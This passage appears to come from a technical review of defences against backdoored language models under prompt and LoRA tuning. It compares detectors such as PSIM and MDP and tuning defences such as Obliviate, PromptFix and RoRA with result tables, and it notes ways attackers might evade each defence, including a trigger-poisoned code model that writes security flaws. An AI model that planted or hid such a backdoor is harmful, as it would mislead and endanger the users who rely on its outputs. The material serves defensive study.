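The user trains two systems from the same backbone. The first is the normal one, which learns from the correct labels. For the second, the detector, the user assigns the training labels at random and trains another soft prompt. With two classes, a clean text is equally likely to have either label, so the detector's expected loss when it gives one class a probability of *p* is

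−½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*)

The average loss on random labels is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.20 at *p* = 0.9. Training therefore makes the detector unsure about ordinary texts, provided that it can't memorise the random labels. No training text contains the trigger, so the link between trigger and label should survive. The system rejects a new text if the detector's confidence exceeds a threshold of 0.7 or 0.75, depending on the model. Otherwise the normal system classifies it.

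The next table shows how PSIM and ONION performed on SST-2 when the user trained a plain soft prompt and the attacker knew only the task. Accuracy losses are in percentage points.

| Backbone and trigger | Success after ONION | Success after PSIM | Accuracy cost of ONION | Accuracy cost of PSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 23.5% | 7.8% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| BERT, sentence | 93.5% | 17.7% | 1.7 | 6.1 |
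| BERT, syntactic | 91.5% | 42.8% | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| RoBERTa, word | 21.2% | 0% | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 90.6% | 0.2% | 1.4 | 0 |
| RoBERTa, syntactic | 78.1% | 10.9% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA, word | 25.7% | 0% | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 95.5% | 0% | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA, syntactic | 89.9% | 50.2% | 2.7 | 1.4 |

PSIM stopped word and sentence triggers almost completely on RoBERTa and LLaMA. Syntactic triggers were harder to stop. If their grammatical pattern also occurs in the user's training texts, the random labels would weaken the pattern's link to the target label. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may be ordinary mistakes on rewritten sentences, which a backdoor detector should not be expected to catch.

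The loss in clean accuracy also varied with the trigger, although the clean test texts were the same. Each trigger had its own poisoned backbone, and the detectors trained on some of these backbones evidently produced confidence scores that were too high for ordinary texts. The largest losses were on CoLA, the grammar task, where PSIM lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 9.7 points with the sentence trigger on BERT. With a clean BERT backbone on SST-2, it lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points, so a user could run it as a precaution.

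PSIM can do worse when the attacker has the user's own data. In that case, on SST-2 with BERT, the sentence trigger still succeeded 31% to 38% of the time under the light tuning methods. PSIM did reasonably well on AG News, which has four classes instead of two. With the same tuning methods, attack success fell to between 7% and 9%, and accuracy fell by about one point. PSIM also kept the word trigger's success rate between 2% and 7% on the lightly tuned Vicuna-7B and MPT-7B.

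One comparison suggests that PSIM doesn't need a frozen backbone, although freezing fits the explanation of how it works. Zhao and colleagues trained the detector in five ways to protect lightly tuned BERT systems from the word trigger. A fully fine-tuned detector left attack success rates of 2.6% to 3.6%, compared with 5.0% to 7.9% for P-tuning v1 and 26.5% to 27.8% for P-tuning v2. Full fine-tuning reduced accuracy more, by 3.4 points against 2.0. Full fine-tuning of the normal system had also left much of this backdoor in place, so the result may not hold where fine-tuning erases the backdoor.

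### Hiding words from the model

PSIM has to train a detector, which could be difficult with only a few examples. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi et al., 2023) proposes masking-differential prompting (MDP) for users with about 16 examples per class. If a trigger determines the prediction, hiding it changes the prediction much more than hiding most other words, which has little effect. Predictions for clean texts should vary less because they usually depend on several words.

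The user first runs the few training examples through the prompted model and stores the probabilities it assigns to every vocabulary word at the blank. These examples serve as anchors. MDP measures how far a new text's probabilities are from each anchor's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ranks the anchors by distance. It then replaces a random word in the text with the mask marker, ranks the anchors again, and compares the two rankings by Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. MDP repeats this with different words masked and flags the text if the coefficient varies too much.

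Suppose a text has *n* words, including one trigger. Masking the trigger gives one value, and masking any other word gives another, with a gap of *g* between them. The standard deviation over all the possible masks is

*g* √(*n* − 1) / *n*

If masking the trigger reverses the ranking and masking any other word leaves it unchanged, *g* is 2. For a ten-word text, the standard deviation is then 0.6, which should be easy to notice.

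Xi and colleagues use the same expression to prove a trade-off for attackers in a simplified setting with one trigger word and one anchor. To stay below a detection threshold γ, the attacker must keep the gap at or below γ*n*/√(*n* − 1). But a strong backdoor needs a large gap, because the prediction has to change when the trigger appears.

By the formula, MDP should also be less sensitive on long texts, where a random mask seldom hides the trigger. In the example, a 100-word text would have a standard deviation of only 0.2. The experiments used five datasets with average lengths of 10 to 24 words, so they do not show how MDP would perform on longer texts such as emails.

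Xi and colleagues tested the defences on RoBERTa-large against five task-specific attacks. The attackers had the full training datasets, while the user had 16 examples per class. Each defence was set to reject about 5% of clean training texts. MDP accepted between 0% and 10.9% of triggered texts, and ONION accepted between 4.1% and 80.6%. Xi and colleagues claim that MDP had the lowest rate in every test, but in their results ONION's rate was lower in three of the 25 tests.

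MDP did particularly well against an attack that requires several trigger words at once, and detected every triggered text on SST-2 and CR. This is probably because masking any one of the words turns the backdoor off, so more of the masks reveal it.

When the group measured changes in the model's confidence instead of using the anchors, the share of triggered texts that MDP accepted on SST-2 rose from 4.8% to 55.5% for one attack. MDP also did worse with prompts made of real words, accepting up to 37.9% of triggered texts. MDP has an optional step that trains the prompt to give stable predictions when clean words are masked, and the group attributes the difference to this step being easier with continuous prompts.

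The paper does not make clear whether the backbone was frozen in these tests. It says in its definitions that the user does not modify the backbone, but refers to prompt-based fine-tuning in its results section. MDP can work either way in principle, because it only requires that the finished system still respond to the trigger.

### Requirements and blind spots

| Defence | What the user needs | Extra work for each text |
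|---|---|---|
| ONION | A language model to compute perplexity | One perplexity calculation per word |
| LMSanitator | Access to the backbone's inside, clean sentences and up to a day of searching | A comparison of signs, with further runs only after a match |
| PSIM | The training texts and a second round of tuning | One run of the detector |
| MDP | A few examples and the probabilities for the whole vocabulary | One run for each masked version |

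LMSanitator adds the least work for a system that handles many clean texts. In tests on P-tuning v2 systems, its monitor increased running time by 7% to 20%. This advantage depends on the frozen backbone, because the monitor reads an output the system has already computed. Users who retrain all the weights could run each text through the original backbone first and check the signs there, but that would roughly double the running time.

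LMSanitator can find only backdoors that produce an abnormal and nearly constant output. Task-specific backdoors and anchor-word attacks may not produce one. NOTABLE, an anchor-word attack, specifies the words the model should favour but does not fix a vector. Wei and colleagues tested neither kind. LMSanitator would also miss a poisoned prompt on a clean backbone, because it searches the backbone without the user's prompt.

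PSIM has nearly the opposite limitation, since Zhao and colleagues tested it only on backdoors that already had a target label. A task-agnostic backdoor has no target label until the user trains the system, and a detector trained on random labels might not make a confident prediction from the backdoor's predefined vector. An attacker who knows about PSIM could also train the trigger to produce less confident predictions. In a two-class task, a probability of 0.65 is enough to change the answer but is below the detector's threshold. PSIM would probably also miss a poisoned prompt, because the user trains a new prompt for the detector.

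MDP tests the finished system, so it could in principle detect a backdoor in either the prompt or the backbone. Xi and colleagues left both BToP and BadPrompt to later work, and described BToP as requiring knowledge of the user's template, although the original attack did not use that knowledge. MDP should work well against BToP, because BToP's trigger changes the output that MDP uses. However, an attacker could insert the trigger twice. If MDP hides one word at a time, the other copy would still control the prediction, and the rankings might never change enough to reveal the trigger.

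## Weakening the backdoor during tuning

A detector leaves the backdoor intact and tries to catch the inputs that would activate it. A user who is already training a prompt or prefix could instead train it to stop the trigger from working. Training on clean data alone does not optimise for this, so a defence has to add to the training objective. It can penalise features that backdoors tend to share, or simulate a trigger and train the prompt to resist it.

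### Obliviate: larger prefixes and flatter attention

Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, penalise typical features of backdoors. Their user trains a prefix, a LoRA update or adapters on clean data and knows nothing about the triggers. Training minimises

*L*_task + λ_amp · *L*_amp + λ_reg · *L*_reg

*L*_task is the ordinary loss on the user's task. *L*_amp is minus the total size of the trained weight matrices, so minimising it makes them larger. Trained parts usually start at or near zero and stay much smaller than the backbone's weights, which lets the backbone, including its backdoor, dominate the output. In prefix tuning, *L*_amp enlarges a helper network that generates the prefix vectors. The user discards this network after training, so *L*_amp can affect the finished model only through the prefix vectors.

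*L*_reg measures how unevenly the start marker spreads its attention over the words of a text. It adds up the norm (the square root of the summed squares) of the attention weights in each layer. With four words, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have a norm of 0.72, while four equal weights of 0.25 have a norm of 0.5. Triggers in poisoned backbones attract unusually strong attention, so a model that has learned to spread its attention evenly over clean text should also give less attention to a trigger.

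A prefix can't even out the attention within a single layer, because it lowers the weights of all the words by the same fraction. If it takes half the attention in the example, the weights become 0.35 and 0.05. The norm falls to 0.36, although the first word still has seven times the weight of each of the others. If *L*_reg counts only the words of the text, as the paper's description suggests, it can reward a prefix just for taking attention away from them. Any change in the trigger's weight relative to other words must come from the prefix's effects on later layers.

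Kim and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa-base with 6,000 training examples per task and prefixes of 30 vectors. Besides POR and NeuBA, they used BadPre, which trains the backbone to fill blanks with random words when a trigger is present. They chose the largest λ values that reduced clean accuracy on validation data by no more than 2%, which a user could do without knowing any triggers. The table shows attack success rates without and with Obliviate, measured by the any-of-six rule. HSOL is a hate-speech dataset.

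| Attack and task | Adapters | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| POR, SST-2 | 100% → 5.18% | 100% → 9.04% | 100% → 4.64% |
| POR, AG News | 100% → 1.98% | 100% → 2.69% | 100% → 1.97% |
| POR, HSOL | 100% → 2.12% | 100% → 4.90% | 100% → 0.22% |
| NeuBA, SST-2 | 100% → 4.79% | 100% → 8.99% | 99.88% → 8.45% |
| NeuBA, AG News | 98.32% → 1.53% | 98.54% → 3.41% | 99.95% → 2.68% |
| NeuBA, HSOL | 98.55% → 5.00% | 99.95% → 3.79% | 99.78% → 3.54% |
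| BadPre, SST-2 | 51.22% → 2.75% | 50.87% → 5.09% | 51.32% → 4.29% |
| BadPre, AG News | 76.73% → 1.15% | 76.78% → 2.80% | 77.24% → 1.47% |
| BadPre, HSOL | 98.37% → 3.03% | 62.62% → 4.47% | 19.38% → 1.63% |

With the defence, the attack's average success rate was 3.1% for adapters, 5.0% for LoRA and 3.2% for prefix tuning. Prefix tuning lost half a percentage point of clean accuracy on average. Random words alone caused errors at a similar rate in the clean fine-tuned systems that Xu and colleagues tested, so the defence may leave little of the backdoor.

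BadPre's rates of about 50% and 75% without a defence come from triggers that all lead to the same label. Kim and colleagues therefore also report the best rate that any single trigger achieved for any one label. For BadPre with prefix tuning on SST-2, that rate was 100% without the defence and 3.17% with it. The highest such rate in the table for any prefix-tuned model with the defence was 6.71%. PSIM, the confidence-based detector, was much less reliable on the same prefix-tuned models, where NeuBA still succeeded at least 94.9% of the time.

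How much each added term helps depends on the attack. Against a task-specific word trigger under prefix tuning, *L*_reg alone cut the success rate from 100% to 3.44%, and *L*_amp alone cut it to 26.10%. Against NeuBA with adapters, *L*_amp mattered more, since the attack succeeded 40.48% of the time without it but only 10.09% without *L*_reg. For task-agnostic attacks, Kim and colleagues report this comparison only with adapters, so it's unclear which term stops POR or NeuBA under prefix tuning.

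The defence was less effective in some cases. A syntactic trigger still succeeded 42.98% of the time under prefix tuning, perhaps because there is no single word to draw attention away from. On SST-2, POR still succeeded 17.46% of the time against BERT-base with prefix tuning and 55.83% with LoRA, though both rates were 3.82% on BERT-large. In question answering on SQuAD, POR triggers lowered the F1 score of a prefix-tuned RoBERTa by 56 points without the defence and by 26 points with it.

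*L*_amp also has no minimum, because weights can always grow, so Kim and colleagues stop after the usual number of training rounds. They also tested the defence against an attacker who enlarges the backbone's weights and trains the triggers to work with less attention. With prefix tuning, this attack succeeded 100% of the time without the defence and 4.78% of the time with it.

### PromptFix: training against a simulated trigger

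Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *PromptFix*, a different group from NeuBA's designers, give the prompt an opponent. They start from a finished classifier with a backdoor, freeze all of it, and add two sets of ten soft tokens. One set, *t*, imitates the trigger. The other, *p*, is a prompt that learns to cancel it. If *y* is the correct label and *y*′ the attacker's, the objective is to choose *p* to minimise

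*w* · loss(*f*(*p*, *x*), *y*) − minₜ loss(*f*(*p*, *t*, *x*), *y*′)

where *w* balances the two parts. The first part keeps clean texts correctly classified. The second contains a search for the *t* that best produces the attacker's label despite the current prompt. Because of the minus sign, the prompt does well when even the best *t* works badly.

The method trains *t* for 100 steps to produce *y*′, then trains *p* for 100 steps to produce the correct label while *t* is present, and repeats this for 25 rounds. Each round can expose a weakness that the previous prompt left. An additional loss keeps the output vector for a clean text close to its value without the prompt. The whole process takes less than an hour on one graphics card.

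The tokens in *t* are weighted blends of word embeddings and never have to be turned into real words, which is the hardest part of reconstructing a trigger. The user doesn't know *y*′ either, so the method tries the possible labels and picks the one that yields the strongest and most stable trigger.

PromptFix supplies triggered text with correct labels, which clean training data lacks. Its results therefore show whether a soft prompt can block a trigger when trained to do so. The main test used 100 poisoned sentiment classifiers built on DistilBERT. The user had only two or four labelled examples, apparently per class. The comparison method, DBS, reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the weights.

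| Method and examples | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.06% | 88.4% |
| DBS, 2 | 12.33% | 64.08% |
| PromptFix, 2 | 15.93% | 75.92% |
| DBS, 4 | 10.60% | 71.22% |
| PromptFix, 4 | 10.56% | 75.19% |

A prompt of ten vectors can suppress most of a backdoor, but a loss of about 13 percentage points in accuracy would be unacceptable for many uses. The prompt may also work partly by making the system less likely to give the attacker's label to any text, with or without a trigger. Suppose the classes are equally common, the attack success rate counts all triggered texts from the other class, and a trigger never makes the attacker's label less likely. Then, with four examples, the system gives the attacker's label to at most 10.56% of clean texts from the other class, so an accuracy of 75.19% means it misclassifies at least 39% of clean texts from the attacker's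 class. Accuracy figures for each class would show whether the prompt has this effect, but the paper doesn't include them.

More data helped. On a subset of ten models, 20 examples per class gave an attack success rate of 6.82% and an accuracy of 81.52%. Accuracy also held up much better on BERT systems for SST-2, which Zhang and colleagues poisoned in five ways:

| Attack | Success before and after | Accuracy before and after |
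|---|---|---|
| LWP (poison spread over the layers) | 99.78% → 21.60% | 91.32% → 90.17% |
| NeuBA | 60.77% → 10.31% | 92.04% → 91.43% |
| EP (only the trigger's embedding changed) | 100% → 12.94% | 90.61% → 90.44% |
| TrojanLM (trigger in a natural sentence) | 87.72% → 34.87% | 90.99% → 85.61% |
| SynBkd (syntactic trigger) | 90.79% → 55.92% | 90.50% → 89.13% |

The syntactic trigger again survived best, probably because a few soft tokens added to a text imitate an inserted word much better than they imitate a rewritten sentence. PromptFix also struggled against SOS, an attack that trains the model to ignore incomplete triggers. The attack's success rate stayed at 72.13%, perhaps because a search that recovers only part of the trigger finds nothing to correct. Taking a vote over the system's predictions for five copies of each text, with ten words masked in each copy, reduced the rate to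 31.16%.

These tests don't quite match the case of a user who inherits a task-agnostic backdoor. The tested classifiers already had their final labels, whereas the label a BToP trigger leads to isn't settled until the user's training ends. For that case, the paper's appendix proposes training a task prompt and a fixing prompt together, but it gives only a formula and no experiment. The formula also includes only one target label for the attacker. BToP plants six triggers that may lead to several labels, so the user would presumably need to search against each label and find one prompt that resists them all.

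### A stronger LoRA update

According to Luong and Chen, backdoors survive LoRA because its updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. Obliviate's *L*_amp is based on a similar explanation. Luong and Chen's remedy, regularised low-rank adaptation (RoRA), changes LoRA in three ways.

- During training, it randomly switches off about 10% of the frozen weights. The update then has to learn more of the task itself.
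- It penalises overlap between the update and the main directions of the original weights.
- After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the original weights.

The penalty is λ(‖*U*ᵀ*B*‖² + ‖*AV*‖²), where *B* and *A* make up the LoRA update and the columns of *U* and *V* are the singular directions of the original matrix. As printed, this formula can't do what Luong and Chen intend. If the original matrix is square and has full rank, its singular directions span the whole space, so multiplying by *U*ᵀ or *V* leaves the norms unchanged. The penalty then equals λ(‖*B*‖² + ‖*A*‖²), which shrinks the update regardless of its direction. The software presumably uses only the leading singular directions.

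The next table compares the two methods on SST-2, using the same kinds of task-specific backdoors as Zhao and colleagues.

| Model and trigger | Success with LoRA | Success with RoRA | Clean accuracy, LoRA and RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 99.70% | 7.48% | 92.00%, 92.46% |
| BERT, sentence | 100% | 10.45% | 92.49%, 91.65% |
| RoBERTa, word | 99.74% | 6.49% | 95.71%, 95.99% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.09% | 17.05% | 95.68%, 95.83% |
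| LLaMA, word | 100% | 2.31% | 95.94%, 93.74% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% | 11.88% | 96.10%, 94.29% |

RoRA also left a lower attack success rate than full fine-tuning in five of the six cases. The comparison is somewhat biased toward RoRA, because Luong and Chen report the best of several runs for RoRA but copy the figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning from Zhao and colleagues. On CoLA, the grammar task, the sentence trigger still succeeded 60.06% of the time on BERT and 74.90% on RoBERTa, though some of the outputs counted as successes may again be correct answers.

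RoRA could also be hard to set up. On LLaMA with the word trigger, switching off 5% of the frozen weights instead of 10% left an attack success rate of 54.13%. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this rate, so they may not notice that the setting is wrong.

Enlarging the update is not enough by itself. When Luong and Chen scaled up an ordinary LoRA update on LLaMA, the attack kept working until the scale was large and then failed abruptly, but very large scales also damaged clean accuracy. With RoRA's two changes to training, the attack failed at much smaller scales, and clean accuracy stayed stable over a wide range. For the sentence trigger on RoBERTa, switching off weights on its own reduced the attack's success rate from 87.09% to 65.68%. The overlap penalty on its own did not help, with a success rate of 93.84%, but all three changes together reduced it to 17.05%.

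Only part of this would carry over to prompts. Switching off some of the backbone's weights while training a prefix might make the prefix learn more of the task, but a prompt works only through the backbone's weights, whereas a LoRA update has its own route from input to output. The overlap penalty can't be applied to a prompt because it compares two weight matrices, and a prompt has none. Rescaling fits prompts worst. A LoRA update multiplies the input, so a larger one can push different texts more strongly towards their correct labels. A prefix of one vector adds the same content to every text in its layer, so enlarging it would push all texts in much the same direction. Obliviate avoids some of this problem by enlarging the prefix during training, when the task loss can still correct the side effects.

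### A poisoned code model

One study suggests that ordinary prompt and prefix tuning can weaken an inherited backdoor without any special defence. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined models that write code. They poisoned CodeGen, a model with 6 billion weights, using an attack called TrojanPuzzle, which hides triggers in the comments that describe a function. When the trigger is present, the model tends to write code with a security flaw. They then applied seven light tuning methods to the poisoned model.

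The test consisted of nine prompts for each of four kinds of flaw. The table counts the outputs that contained the flaw.

| Flaw | Poisoned model | LoRA | Prefix tuning | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to forbidden files) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in a web page) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SQL injection (altering a database query) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
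| Unsafe deserialisation (loading untrusted data as program objects) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 36 | 19 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

The fall from 19 to 7 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 7 and 11 and the small rise in SQL injection could easily be. The test therefore gives little evidence about which tuning method weakens the backdoor most. It also didn't include a fully fine-tuned model for comparison.

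The tuning data probably explain most of the apparent conflict with the high survival rates in classifiers. Elsewhere in the study, Lee and colleagues tuned their models on about 140,000 code samples that they had screened and repaired to remove security flaws, including the four kinds in this test. They presumably used the same data in the poisoning test, though they don't state this. Tuning on securely written database queries trains a code model to write safe code in the very situation where the backdoor calls for a flaw. This makes the attacker's preferred output less likely, even if the trigger never appears in the tuning data. Correctly labelled film reviews don't counter a classifier's backdoor in the same way, because they contain no information about how to treat the word "cf".

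The backdoor was also weaker to begin with. Before tuning, 53% of outputs had flaws, and the poison may not have caused all of them. In the study's main experiment, about 35% of the working programs written by the unpoisoned CodeGen model were insecure, compared with 24% after prefix tuning and 22% after soft-prompt tuning. Some of the poisoned model's improvement may therefore reflect the same general gain in security rather than a weaker backdoor. The poisoned model had a proportionally larger drop in flaws, but it was tested on different prompts, and Lee and colleagues did not run those 36 prompts on an unpoisoned model.

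The result is still useful to someone who can say in advance what harm a backdoor would do and can collect examples of the opposite behaviour. This is easier for insecure code than for sentiment analysis, where the attacker's label is correct for many ordinary texts.

### Masked or removed

A low attack success rate in the finished system can mean either that tuning removed the backdoor from the weights or that it only masked it. In a masked backdoor, the trigger still produces a response inside the model, but that response no longer determines the output. Tuning with a frozen backbone can only mask the backdoor. Obliviate's prefix and PromptFix's prompt leave every weight as the attacker set it, so searching the backbone for planted vectors would give the same result as before tuning.

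This matters because many tasks can share one backbone. If a company protects its spam filter with an Obliviate prefix and then trains an ordinary prompt on the same backbone to sort customer complaints, the complaint sorter inherits the full backdoor. The spam filter also loses its protection if someone later replaces its prefix with one trained in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fixing prompt is small and would be easy to publish as a patch for a released model. Such a patch makes sense for a finished classifier that others use unchanged, but it offers no assurance to users who build new tasks on the backbone, because the prompt learned to resist triggers for one set of labels.

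The case of LoRA is less clear because the user can add the update to the original weights and distribute the sum as a new model. Luong and Chen distinguish between cancelling the part of the weights that responds to the trigger and making the response to the clean content strong enough to outweigh it. RoRA is designed to do the second, so the merged model may still contain a backdoor that is outweighed only on the task used for tuning. They did not train a merged model on a new task to see whether the trigger would start working again.

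Removing the backdoor for everyone requires changing the backbone itself. Kim and colleagues tested RECIPE, which does this by continuing the pretraining with a penalty on the weights. After RECIPE, POR's success rate on SST-2 was 12.72% with prefix tuning, 25.05% with LoRA and 32.38% with adapters. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points, and light tuning could not recover the loss because the altered weights were frozen again. Using Obliviate on the unrepaired backbone gave a lower success rate and higher clean accuracy with all three tuning methods. With prefix tuning, combining RECIPE and Obliviate cut the success rate to 6.19% but lowered clean accuracy to 88.69%, compared with 91.21% for Obliviate alone.

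In these tests, masking therefore protected a single system better than the attempted removal did, and lost less accuracy. But RECIPE's partial protection extends to every later user of the backbone, including those who don't know it was poisoned.
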